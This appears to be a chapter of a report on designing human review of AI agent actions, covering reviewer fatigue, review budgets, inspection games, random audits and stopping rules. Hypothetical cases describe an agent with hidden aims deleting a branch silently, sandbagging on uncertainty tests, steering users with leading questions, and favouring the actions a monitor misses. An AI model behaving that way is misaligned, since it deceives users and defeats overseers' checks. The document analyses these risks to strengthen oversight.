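A team can also plant known bad actions among the real ones, without letting the planted ones run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists these tests, which it calls canaries, among the safeguards that keep working when a reviewer's judgement gets worse. Canaries would let the team measure h instead of assuming it. They might also raise h, since Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* warns that this effect has been hard to reduce.

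Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them, is a separate problem from rarity. Hospitals have studied its medical counterpart, alarm or alert fatigue, for much longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed over a million reminders shown to 112 clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

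But clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Several alerts at once, many of them repeats, seem to have done more harm than a heavy workload. The study compared clinicians with one another, so something else about those with many reminders could explain the result, and ignoring a reminder is often the right decision. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share people override. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift described themselves as less vigilant than nurses with fewer than ten, and overrode more alerts. It cautions that the design can't establish the cause.

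Automation bias could affect even reviewers who are fresh and have few cases. People with this bias trust a machine's output too much and stop forming their own view, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. An auditor might pass an action because its suspicion score is low, or an operator might accept the option an agent recommends. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also gave them false confidence.

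### When more reviews catch fewer bad actions

Sending more actions to a person can reduce the number of bad ones caught if the share of bad actions that reviewers catch (h) falls as they review more. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, ten of them bad, and a monitor can select 50 that include eight of the ten. Assume h is 17% for the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, based roughly on Anthropic's study. Over 100 such sessions, the agent takes 1,000 bad actions.

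| What the user reviews | Bad actions shown | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that the monitor picks | 800 | 136 |
| All 200, in the order the agent takes them | 1,000 | 80 |
| All 200, with the monitor's 50 first | 1,000 | 146 |

Reviewing everything in order catches fewer bad actions because the user spends most of their best attention on harmless ones. Starting with the actions the monitor selects avoids this, and a tired review of the rest is still slightly better than none. Auditors can work in that order when they check actions after they have run, but a user who approves actions live usually can't, because the agent needs an answer to each request before it goes on to the next.

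Even the best order may not help if a long list makes people hurry from the start. If the prospect of 200 reviews cut h to 10% for all of them, the user would catch 100 bad actions, fewer than with 50 reviews. The user sees 25% more bad actions with 200 reviews than with 50, so if h falls equally for every review, the user catches more with the longer list only if h falls by less than a fifth.

Turan simulated a similar trade-off on the set of 125 actions, most of which his labels treat as needing a person's approval or a block. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a bad action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions, even though some dangerous ones never reached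 the reviewer. If the reviewer could do 50 reviews before tiring, the best share to send rose to 72%. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed fatigue. Nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of agents.

The right number of reviews therefore depends on how quickly h falls, which a team would have to measure on its own reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with its study, because someone checking one database change they know is risky is in a very different position from a tester on the sixtieth routine prompt.

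## What happens if the agent does not cooperate?

People can only check the risky actions that reach them. So far, when an action hasn't reached a person, it has usually been because an agent or a monitor judged badly. An agent might also have aims of its own that are easier to achieve if nobody checks its actions.

### Three agents with the same instruction

Suppose three agents are each told to clean up old branches, and each finds a remote branch that a colleague may still need. The first shares the user's aims and can tell when it is unsure, so it asks. The second also shares the user's aims but is wrongly confident that "old branches" includes remote ones, so it deletes the branch. The third has a different aim, which deleting the branch happens to serve. It deletes the branch and says nothing because it can tell that the user might object.

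Asking operators works for the first agent as long as someone has time to answer. It works in part for the second, which asks about the gaps it notices in its instructions, but in tests current agents miss many such gaps. The third agent could score 99% on those tests by asking about 99 of 100 unclear instructions and keeping quiet about the one that matters to its own aim. Training an agent to recognise uncertainty helps the second agent but not the third, which already knows that it ought to ask.

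An outside monitor can flag the deletion in all three cases, because its score doesn't depend on the agent admitting doubt (auto mode's monitor doesn't read the agent's explanations). But if the monitor can't detect that other people use the branch, it will miss the deletion whether the agent is careless or hostile.

A monitor's measured error rate is also a less reliable guide to its performance on the third agent. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions in a test of honest mistakes. The second agent's future mistakes will probably resemble those in the test, so the monitor should catch about 80% of them too. An agent with other aims may favour the harmful actions that the monitor is worst at detecting, and the monitor could then catch a much smaller share.

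| Agent | If oversight relies on its questions | If an outside monitor selects its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the operator's aims and knows its limits | Works if someone can answer | Adds little |
| Shares the aims but misjudges its limits | Covers only the doubts it notices | Catches other mistakes that the monitor understands |
| Has other aims | Can fail by silence | Can still work, but perhaps less well than in tests |

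One part of conservatism doesn't need the agent's cooperation. If the software around the agent blocks the deletion of remote branches without the user's approval, the second and third agents have to request approval like the first, though they may still choose how to word the request.

### Questions that steer the answer

Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that when an agent's goal depends on what its users do, the agent by default has an incentive to optimise the users along with everything else. For example, a task AGI that takes instructions will predict more success if it receives easier ones. This incentive doesn't require a hostile aim, so it could affect the first two agents as well.

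Suppose an agent asks whichever question gives it the best chance of completing the task set by the user's answer. It completes 99% of requests to delete local branches, but only 70% of requests that include remote ones. Asked neutrally, 60% of users say they mean local branches and 40% say they mean both. If the agent asks "Just the local ones, right?", 90% say local. Its expected success rate is 87.4% with the neutral question and 96.1% with the leading one, so it asks the leading question. As a result, 30% of users have only their local branches deleted when they wanted both deleted.

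It is a mistake to let the agent treat the user's instruction as something it can change to improve its results. If the agent calculated the value of information from the user's losses, it would favour a neutral question, because the answers reveal more about what the user meant. The calculation has to treat the user's wishes as fixed, so that the agent gets credit for learning what they are but not for changing them.

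An agent can also influence an answer by choosing whom to ask. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent learns its goal by asking a parent. The mother would give the correct goal, but the father is closer, so an ordinary agent asks him. It then measures its results by his answer, which makes them look better than they are. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent can push what it learns in a direction it chooses, and warns that an agent may even accept a guaranteed loss under every possible goal to do so.

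The paper's "counterfactual" version of the agent learns to ask the mother. But designers who want to rule out influence altogether have to specify a lot in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. A team with ordinary software agents can take the easier option of deciding for itself who approves deletions.

Explanations raise the same difficulty. Arbital lists as an open problem how an AI could explain things to its programmers without choosing the explanation for its effect on them. In the discussion under that page, Yudkowsky worried that an agent looking for a plan people would approve might find an extreme one that they approved by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad plan in 100, a bad plan picked at random has a 1% chance of getting through. But among 1,000 bad plans, about ten would get through, and a search for approval tends to find those.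 Christiano accepted that something could go wrong if an agent optimised its plans to avoid objections, though he thought this should never happen.

These arguments are theoretical and concern very capable agents, but they support some simple precautions now. Software can build the approval request from the command itself and show the command's target and effects in a standard format, instead of relying on the agent's wording. Developers can reward an agent for asking a useful question without rewarding it for getting a convenient answer. Trinh and colleagues' training reward, for example, depended on whether the question concerned a real gap, not on the answer.

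Operators should also avoid penalizing honesty. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave language models a choice of reports, from truthful ones to ones that left everything out. The models overwhelmingly left things out when the audits depended on what they reported and the experimenters spelled out the payoffs, but overwhelmingly told the truth when the audits didn't depend on the report. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs themselves, so they seem to respond more to a stated incentive than to one they have to infer.

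In simulations where reporters always chose the report that benefited them most, a minimum audit rate of 10%, regardless of what was reported, was enough to make 98.4% of reports truthful. An agent that gets extra scrutiny only when it admits doubt has a similar reason to hide its doubt, and checking some of its actions regardless of what it admits would weaken that reason.

### Inspection games

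Tax authorities and arms inspectors have long dealt with people who may not want to be honest. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation and assumes that any violation will be planned strategically. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write in *Inspection games in arms control* that inspections ideally lead the other side to obey. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. This limit is similar to the review budget of the team with 10,000 actions a day.

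Suppose a violation gains b if nobody sees it and costs c if an inspector catches it, while obeying gains nothing. If the inspector checks with probability q and never misses a violation, a violator can expect

(1 − q) × b − q × c

This is negative, so the violation doesn't pay, when

q > b/(b + c)

If the penalty for a violation is 99 times the gain, inspections deter it once their probability exceeds 1%. If the penalty is 9 times the gain, the probability has to exceed 10%. A team that reviews 50 of 10,000 actions at random checks 0.5% of them, so the penalty would have to be more than 199 times the gain to deter violations.

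Inspectors sometimes miss violations, so *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) includes the chance that an inspection catches one, which is h in the earlier formulas. The threshold then becomes b/(h(b + c)). If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's study with testers, the 1% threshold rises to about 7% and the 10% threshold to about 74%. If h falls to 5%, as it did late in the testers' sessions, even reviewing every action wouldn't deter an agent with b = 1 and c = 9.

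Inspectors randomise because the person under inspection can exploit any fixed choice. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a simple example. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the person under inspection, and the second is the inspector's.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Person violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Person obeys | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always checks, the person obeys and the checks are wasted, but if the inspector then stops, the person breaks the rules and the inspector has to start again. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to check two-thirds of the time and the person to break the rules a quarter of the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 lowers the inspection rate to a half but leaves the violation rate at a quarter, because the violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs.

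The timing of inspections matters when the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best schedule for a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. With two days, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector should come on the first day with probability one-third. The probability is below one-half because a first-day visit tells the violator that the second day is free. The violator can then expect a third of the gain whether it acts on the first day or waits to see if the inspector comes.

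An inspector can do better by announcing the odds of inspection in advance and sticking to them. Maschler (1966) introduced this idea in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. In von Stengel's version, the other side obeys as long as any inspections remain. A team could likewise tell its agents how often it audits at random without saying which actions it will pick. It could also select each action independently with 1% probability, so that no audit is known to be the last. With 10,000 actions a day, that usually means between 80 and 120 audits, so reviewers need some spare capacity.

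### Does deterrence work on an AI?

The formula describes someone who weighs a possible penalty before acting, but a language model may come to behave well in some other way. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" only to mean that a training signal makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. It models two AI systems in training, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. The audit rate at which giving bad answers stops increasing expected reward is the same b/(b + c), written in terms of rewards.

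Agarwal and colleagues also find that this balance isn't stable. As the solver improves, auditing mostly takes effort and raises false alarms, so the auditor does less of it, and bad answers begin to earn the solver more reward again. They therefore kept adjusting the rewards during training, which reduced made-up content in programming answers by up to 52%. A human team may create the same problem if it cuts audits after a month with few problems.

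Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested how often to audit during training. They trained small language models using an imperfect automatic scorer and audited a share of the answers. They scored the audited answers with a better scorer instead, and penalized the model if the first scorer had overrated an answer by too much. They then varied the audit rate while keeping the expected penalty (the audit rate times the size of the penalty) constant.

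Wang and colleagues found that frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, although the standard economic model predicts that all these combinations should deter equally well, much as a 1% chance of losing 99 deters about as well as a 10% chance of losing 9. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the model's win rate with independent judges by about four percentage points, while rare, severe audits barely beat no audits. This may be partly because a model in training learns only from the fines it receives. More audits also made the scores more accurate, which could have helped even without fines.

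Random audits helped as much per audit as audits targeted at answers that looked overrated. With the targeted audits, Wang and colleagues also found a small excess of answers just below the threshold, a first sign that a model can adapt to a rule it can anticipate. This result comes from small models in training, so it is only suggestive for deployed agents, but it is another reason to keep some audits unpredictable.

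It is unclear what c would be once an agent is in use. An operator can shut the agent down, restrict it or retrain it, but these penalties deter the agent only if it considers them when choosing what to do. If no penalty affects its choices, c is 0 and b/(b + c) is 1, so inspecting only some of its actions will not deter it. Penalties also don't deter the overconfident agent, because it doesn't know that it is doing anything wrong.

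The formula also stops being useful if the agent needs to succeed only once. If b is a million and c is 99, the inspection probability has to exceed 99.99%. Random audits can still catch violations that they don't deter, but they are much more likely to catch an agent that commits many. With perfect reviewers and a 1% audit rate, an agent that commits one violation has a 99% chance of going unseen, while an agent that commits 500 has less than a 1% chance of getting through them all unseen.

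Von Stengel's example of nuclear theft is somewhere in between. The thief takes a little material at a time and gets the largest reward only after taking enough for a bomb, so inspectors have several chances to stop the thefts before then. Audits could similarly protect against harm that takes many steps, if reviewers can recognise an early step as part of something worse.

Some violations leave no time for this. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies agreements under which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time for the inspection to serve its purpose. If a single irreversible action could cause a disaster, the team has to check every action of that kind before it runs, which may be feasible if there are few of them. If 30 of the 10,000 daily actions are both irreversible and serious, a team with 50 reviews can check all 30 first, provided its software can identify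 them.

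## How can questions and audits share one review budget?

A team that checks its most dangerous actions first still has to divide the remaining reviews among its agents' questions, the actions its monitor picks out and any random checks, which all take the same people's time. One way to do this combines asking, ranking and random checks. The design is assembled here from parts that researchers and companies have tried separately, often in fraud detection, but nobody seems to have published a test of the whole.

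### The design, step by step

1. Before acting, the agent asks its operator about any case it finds unfamiliar or unclear.
2. An outside monitor scores each remaining action separately for malice, novelty and ambiguity, and reviewers check the top of each list.
3. Software picks a few of the other actions at random, and reviewers check those as well.
4. The team uses the answers and decisions to update the scores and to decide how many reviews each list gets.

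*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that would work for deciding when an agent should ask its operators. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would cost more than the agent may spend without approval. The rule doesn't limit the number of questions, so a team with a fixed review budget has to cap them and answer the most valuable ones first. The team also has to reserve some reviews for audits, or a badly tuned agent could use up the whole budget with questions.

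If the monitor could reliably estimate whether the operator would object, one list would be enough. Few teams have enough recorded objections to train such a monitor, and until they do, separate lists keep cases of suspected malice from taking up every review. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a similar division. It uses part of the budget for checking the riskiest payments to check random payments, payments the classifier is unsure about, or payments selected without fraud labels. The comparison is loose, though, because uncertainty about whether a payment is fraudulent differs from uncertainty about what an operator meant.

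The shares can change as results come in. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) mixes several selection methods and adjusts the probability of using each according to the rewards it brings. Each probability has a minimum and a maximum, so the program can switch quickly when a different method becomes the best. For a team reviewing agents, a minimum would also keep the novelty list in use after a few unlucky days.

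The team should not treat approval of one action as permission for another, which caused many of auto mode's mistakes. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can have a second agent review risky actions, and a user can override a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override covers one retry of exactly that action, and the reviewing agent can still refuse it. Similarly, in the combined design, approval to delete one remote branch could make the next such deletion less novel without authorising it.

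### How many reviews should each list get?

In the earlier example, 50 of the team's 10,000 daily actions are bad, and ten of those look malicious. With all 100 reviews, the malice score caught 8.4 bad actions on average, eight of them malicious-looking. Suppose the team now gives the malice list 50 reviews, which catch six of the ten, and gives novelty and ambiguity 25 reviews each. If the split catches a share r of the other 40 bad actions, it does better than the single score when

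6 + 40r > 8.4

r > 2.4/40 = 6%

This is a low threshold. Fifty random reviews would catch about 0.5% of the 40, so the two new lists only have to do about 12 times better than chance. The first 50 reviews from the malice list do 120 times better than chance, but the next 50 catch only two more malicious-looking actions.

The bar is much higher if malicious-looking actions do more damage. Suppose each does ten times as much harm as any other bad action. Counting harm in units of one ordinary bad action, the single score prevents 8 × 10 + 0.4 = 80.4 units, and the split prevents 6 × 10 + 40r. The split is better when

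60 + 40r > 80.4

r > 20.4/40 = 51%

The novelty and ambiguity lists would have to find more than 20 bad actions in 50 reviews, about a hundred times better than chance. That seems unlikely, given how badly current methods detect unclear instructions. With the earlier prices of $10,000 for a malicious-looking action and $500 for any other, the ratio is 20 to 1 and r would have to exceed 100%, so this split would lose even if both lists were perfect.

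Moving fewer reviews could still be worthwhile. Suppose the actions ranked 91st to 100th for malice include a malicious-looking one only once in ten days. If that action would do ten times the harm of a bad action on the novelty list, those ten reviews prevent about one unit of harm a day. They would prevent the same amount on the novelty list by catching one bad action a day. The team should keep moving reviews until the last review on each list prevents about the same amount of harm.

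The agents' questions can count toward the 50 reviews for novelty and ambiguity, since the calculation is the same whether a question or an outside score flags a bad action. Assuming equal harm, 50 questions a day would be a net gain if just three of them stopped something the operator would have rejected. Questions may also have a higher h, because they go to the user, who knows what the instruction meant.

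Random reviews also use part of the budget. If the team moved ten reviews from the malice list to random review and caught five cases from that list instead of six, r would have to exceed about 8% with equal harm and 76% with tenfold harm for the switch to be worthwhile.

### Split budgets in customs and tax offices

The closest published test of a split budget comes from customs inspection. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) simulated several years of inspections using real import records from three African countries. Once the simulation had settled, a model chose a tenth of each week's imports for inspection and learned from what the officers found. In one version, it always chose the most suspicious goods. In another, it chose nine-tenths of the goods that way and the rest at random. The table shows the extra duty collected towards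 the end of the simulation, as a share of the most that any choice of goods could have raised.

| Country | All inspections by suspicion | 90% by suspicion, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the random inspections could directly affect only about 1% of the revenue, so the gain in country T came almost entirely from what the model learned. Trade there had changed; for example, a different country of origin became dominant for one category of goods from 2017. If only the goods the model already flagged were inspected, it had little chance of picking up such changes. Choosing uncertain and varied goods for the extra tenth, instead of random ones, raised the figure for country T only to 57.7%.

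The team with 10,000 actions a day shouldn't expect such a large gain. Country T had about 16,000 imports a week, of which 8% were fraudulent, so 160 random inspections a week would find about 13 frauds. With ten random reviews a day, the team would find a bad action only once every few weeks.

Tax audits give a less dramatic result. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also uses the results to train a risk score that helps it choose other returns for targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single budget could serve both purposes. The study simulated choosing 600 audits a year from over 10,000 returns, using real audit results from 2006 to 2014.

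| How the program chose returns | Unreported tax found | Bias in its estimate of average underreporting | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest predicted, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Here, a program that always took the top of the list found as much money as any other. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the returns varied so much from year to year that the program kept getting new cases anyway. Choosing a tenth at random made the estimate much less biased and reduced revenue by about 5% at most, which was within the margin of error. For a team with agents, random reviews may therefore add little while the agents' work stays the same, but without them the team may not notice a change.

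A random choice can give some actions a higher chance of review than others. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose choosing insurance claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. Applied to AI actions, with 100 reviews and an expected 50 bad actions, the chance of review would be twice the estimated probability that an action is bad. An action rated at 10% would have a 20% chance of review, and one rated at 0.1% would have a 0.2% chance. In their simulations, this method appeared to learn the true pattern of fraud, while always investigating the claims rated most likely to be fraudulent could fail to. They also prove that a model can update on selected claims as if the insurer had chosen them at random, provided the model's general form is right and the selection depends only on what the insurer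 has already seen. Always investigating the top-rated claims can fail because those claims may never supply the evidence the model needs.

Unequal chances of selection distort simple averages, so one of Henderson and colleagues' methods corrects for them. A return with a 2% chance of selection, for example, counts as 50 returns. This cut the bias to 0.4%, and the method still found $41.5 million. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 31% across runs, because a few unlikely selections can change the result a lot.

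### What can random reviews prove?

Random reviews are a weak way to catch bad actions. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) describes the share of fraud that random inspections detect as a linear function of inspection capacity, so reviewing 1% of actions catches about 1% of the bad ones. Apart from any deterrent effect, random reviews are mainly useful for measuring what the lists miss.

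Suppose reviewers check 300 random actions that no list or question had flagged, and find nothing wrong. If a share q of unflagged actions were bad, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of unflagged actions are bad. With 9,900 unflagged actions a day, up to about 99 of them could still be bad.

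That is twice as many as the team has. Since only 0.5% of all the AI's actions are bad, finding no bad actions in a sample of 300 doesn't even show that the lists help at all. With the single malice score, about 42 bad actions a day go unflagged, and 300 reviews would still have a 28% chance of finding none of them.

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or about ten bad actions a day, the team would need about 3,000 reviews that find no bad actions, which would take 300 days at ten reviews a day. If 42 bad actions a day were getting through, the team would find about 13 in 3,000 reviews. That would give them a fair estimate of the rate, though the agents and their work might have changed by then.

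These figures hold only if reviewers notice every bad action they see. If tired or hurried reviewers catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the upper limit on the share of bad actions after 300 apparently clean reviews rises from 1% to about 7%, or more than 700 actions a day. The team would have to plant known bad actions to find out how far it can trust a clean result. Random reviews are also likely to miss rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, 97% of samples of 300 won't contain one.

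### What should happen when the reviews run out?

The team may use up its 100 reviews by four in the afternoon, while its agents still have actions that need review. It can allow an action, hold it until someone is free, have the agent do something narrower or easier to reverse, or stop the session. The table gives invented losses for two actions. For the branches, it keeps the earlier estimate of a 10% chance of losing $5,000.

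| Rule | What the team loses | Deleting old remote branches | Installing a common software package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | The expected damage, p × L | $500 | $1 |
| Hold it until tomorrow | Time | $40 | $40 |
| Do something narrower or reversible | Work left undone, plus any harm from the alternative | $15 | $15 |
| Stop the session | Everything else the agent would have done | $200 | $200 |

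The agent should delete only the local branches and install the package. A team would lose more by applying one rule to every action, so the software should choose the rule for each one.

The usual form of conservatism is to hold an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that during long tasks the agent pause, notify a person by email or chat, and resume when that person approves. This works when reviewers are busy for an afternoon, but if there are too few reviewers every day, the backlog of held actions keeps growing.

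Allowing the action lets work continue. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the queue for experts has a maximum length, set at eight questions in the experiments. When it is full, the user gets the language model's answer without review, however unreliable it may be. Their model gives every wrong answer the same penalty, so the damage from any one is limited. But an agent's worst action may do thousands of times more harm than its average mistake, and a full queue is a poor reason to allow it. Some actions can be prohibited regardless of the queue. Anthropic designed auto mode's monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

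When an agent has a narrower or reversible alternative, choosing it often requires the least review. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the monitor, because the user can inspect the edits later through version control. When Codex's reviewing agent refuses an action, Codex receives instructions to continue only with a materially safer alternative, to stop and ask if there isn't one, and not to pursue the same result through a workaround.

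*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

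Three interruptions would fit easily into a budget of 100 reviews, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. A safer alternative isn't always available, as with the two suppliers.

Stopping the session loses the most work, but it prevents an agent from retrying repeatedly. Claude Code's auto mode stops after three blocks in a row. It normally returns to the user, but Anthropic explains that it ends the process when it runs in the background with no way to ask anyone. Codex interrupts the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. It handles timed-out reviews separately, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

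Suppose an overeager agent keeps attempting dangerous actions, the monitor misses each one independently with a 17% chance, and the session stops after three blocks in a row. The chance that the monitor blocks the first three attempts is 0.83³, or 57%, so there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the session stops. Without a limit, one would almost certainly get through eventually. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a monitor that catches one attempt may be more likely to catch the next.

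A robot needs a more careful way to stop. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes control software that gives a robot a limited number of attempts to recover from a failure. When the attempts run out, the software must escalate or end the task. After an unsafe action, it brings the robot to a safe stop and hands over to a person. Software agents can need a safe stop too, because ending a process halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

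These stopping rules count blocks or failed attempts, and most depend on someone being available to take over. Handing the work back to the user doesn't help if the user is the reviewer who has run out of time. In that case, the only safe choices are to hold the action, find an alternative or end the work.

If the reviews run out every day, the team can reduce the demand for them. When routine actions need too many reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before they teach the reviewing agent to approve more. For example, they can let Codex write to a scratch folder or run a project's tests without review. OpenAI warns against broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", because a Python program can do almost anything.
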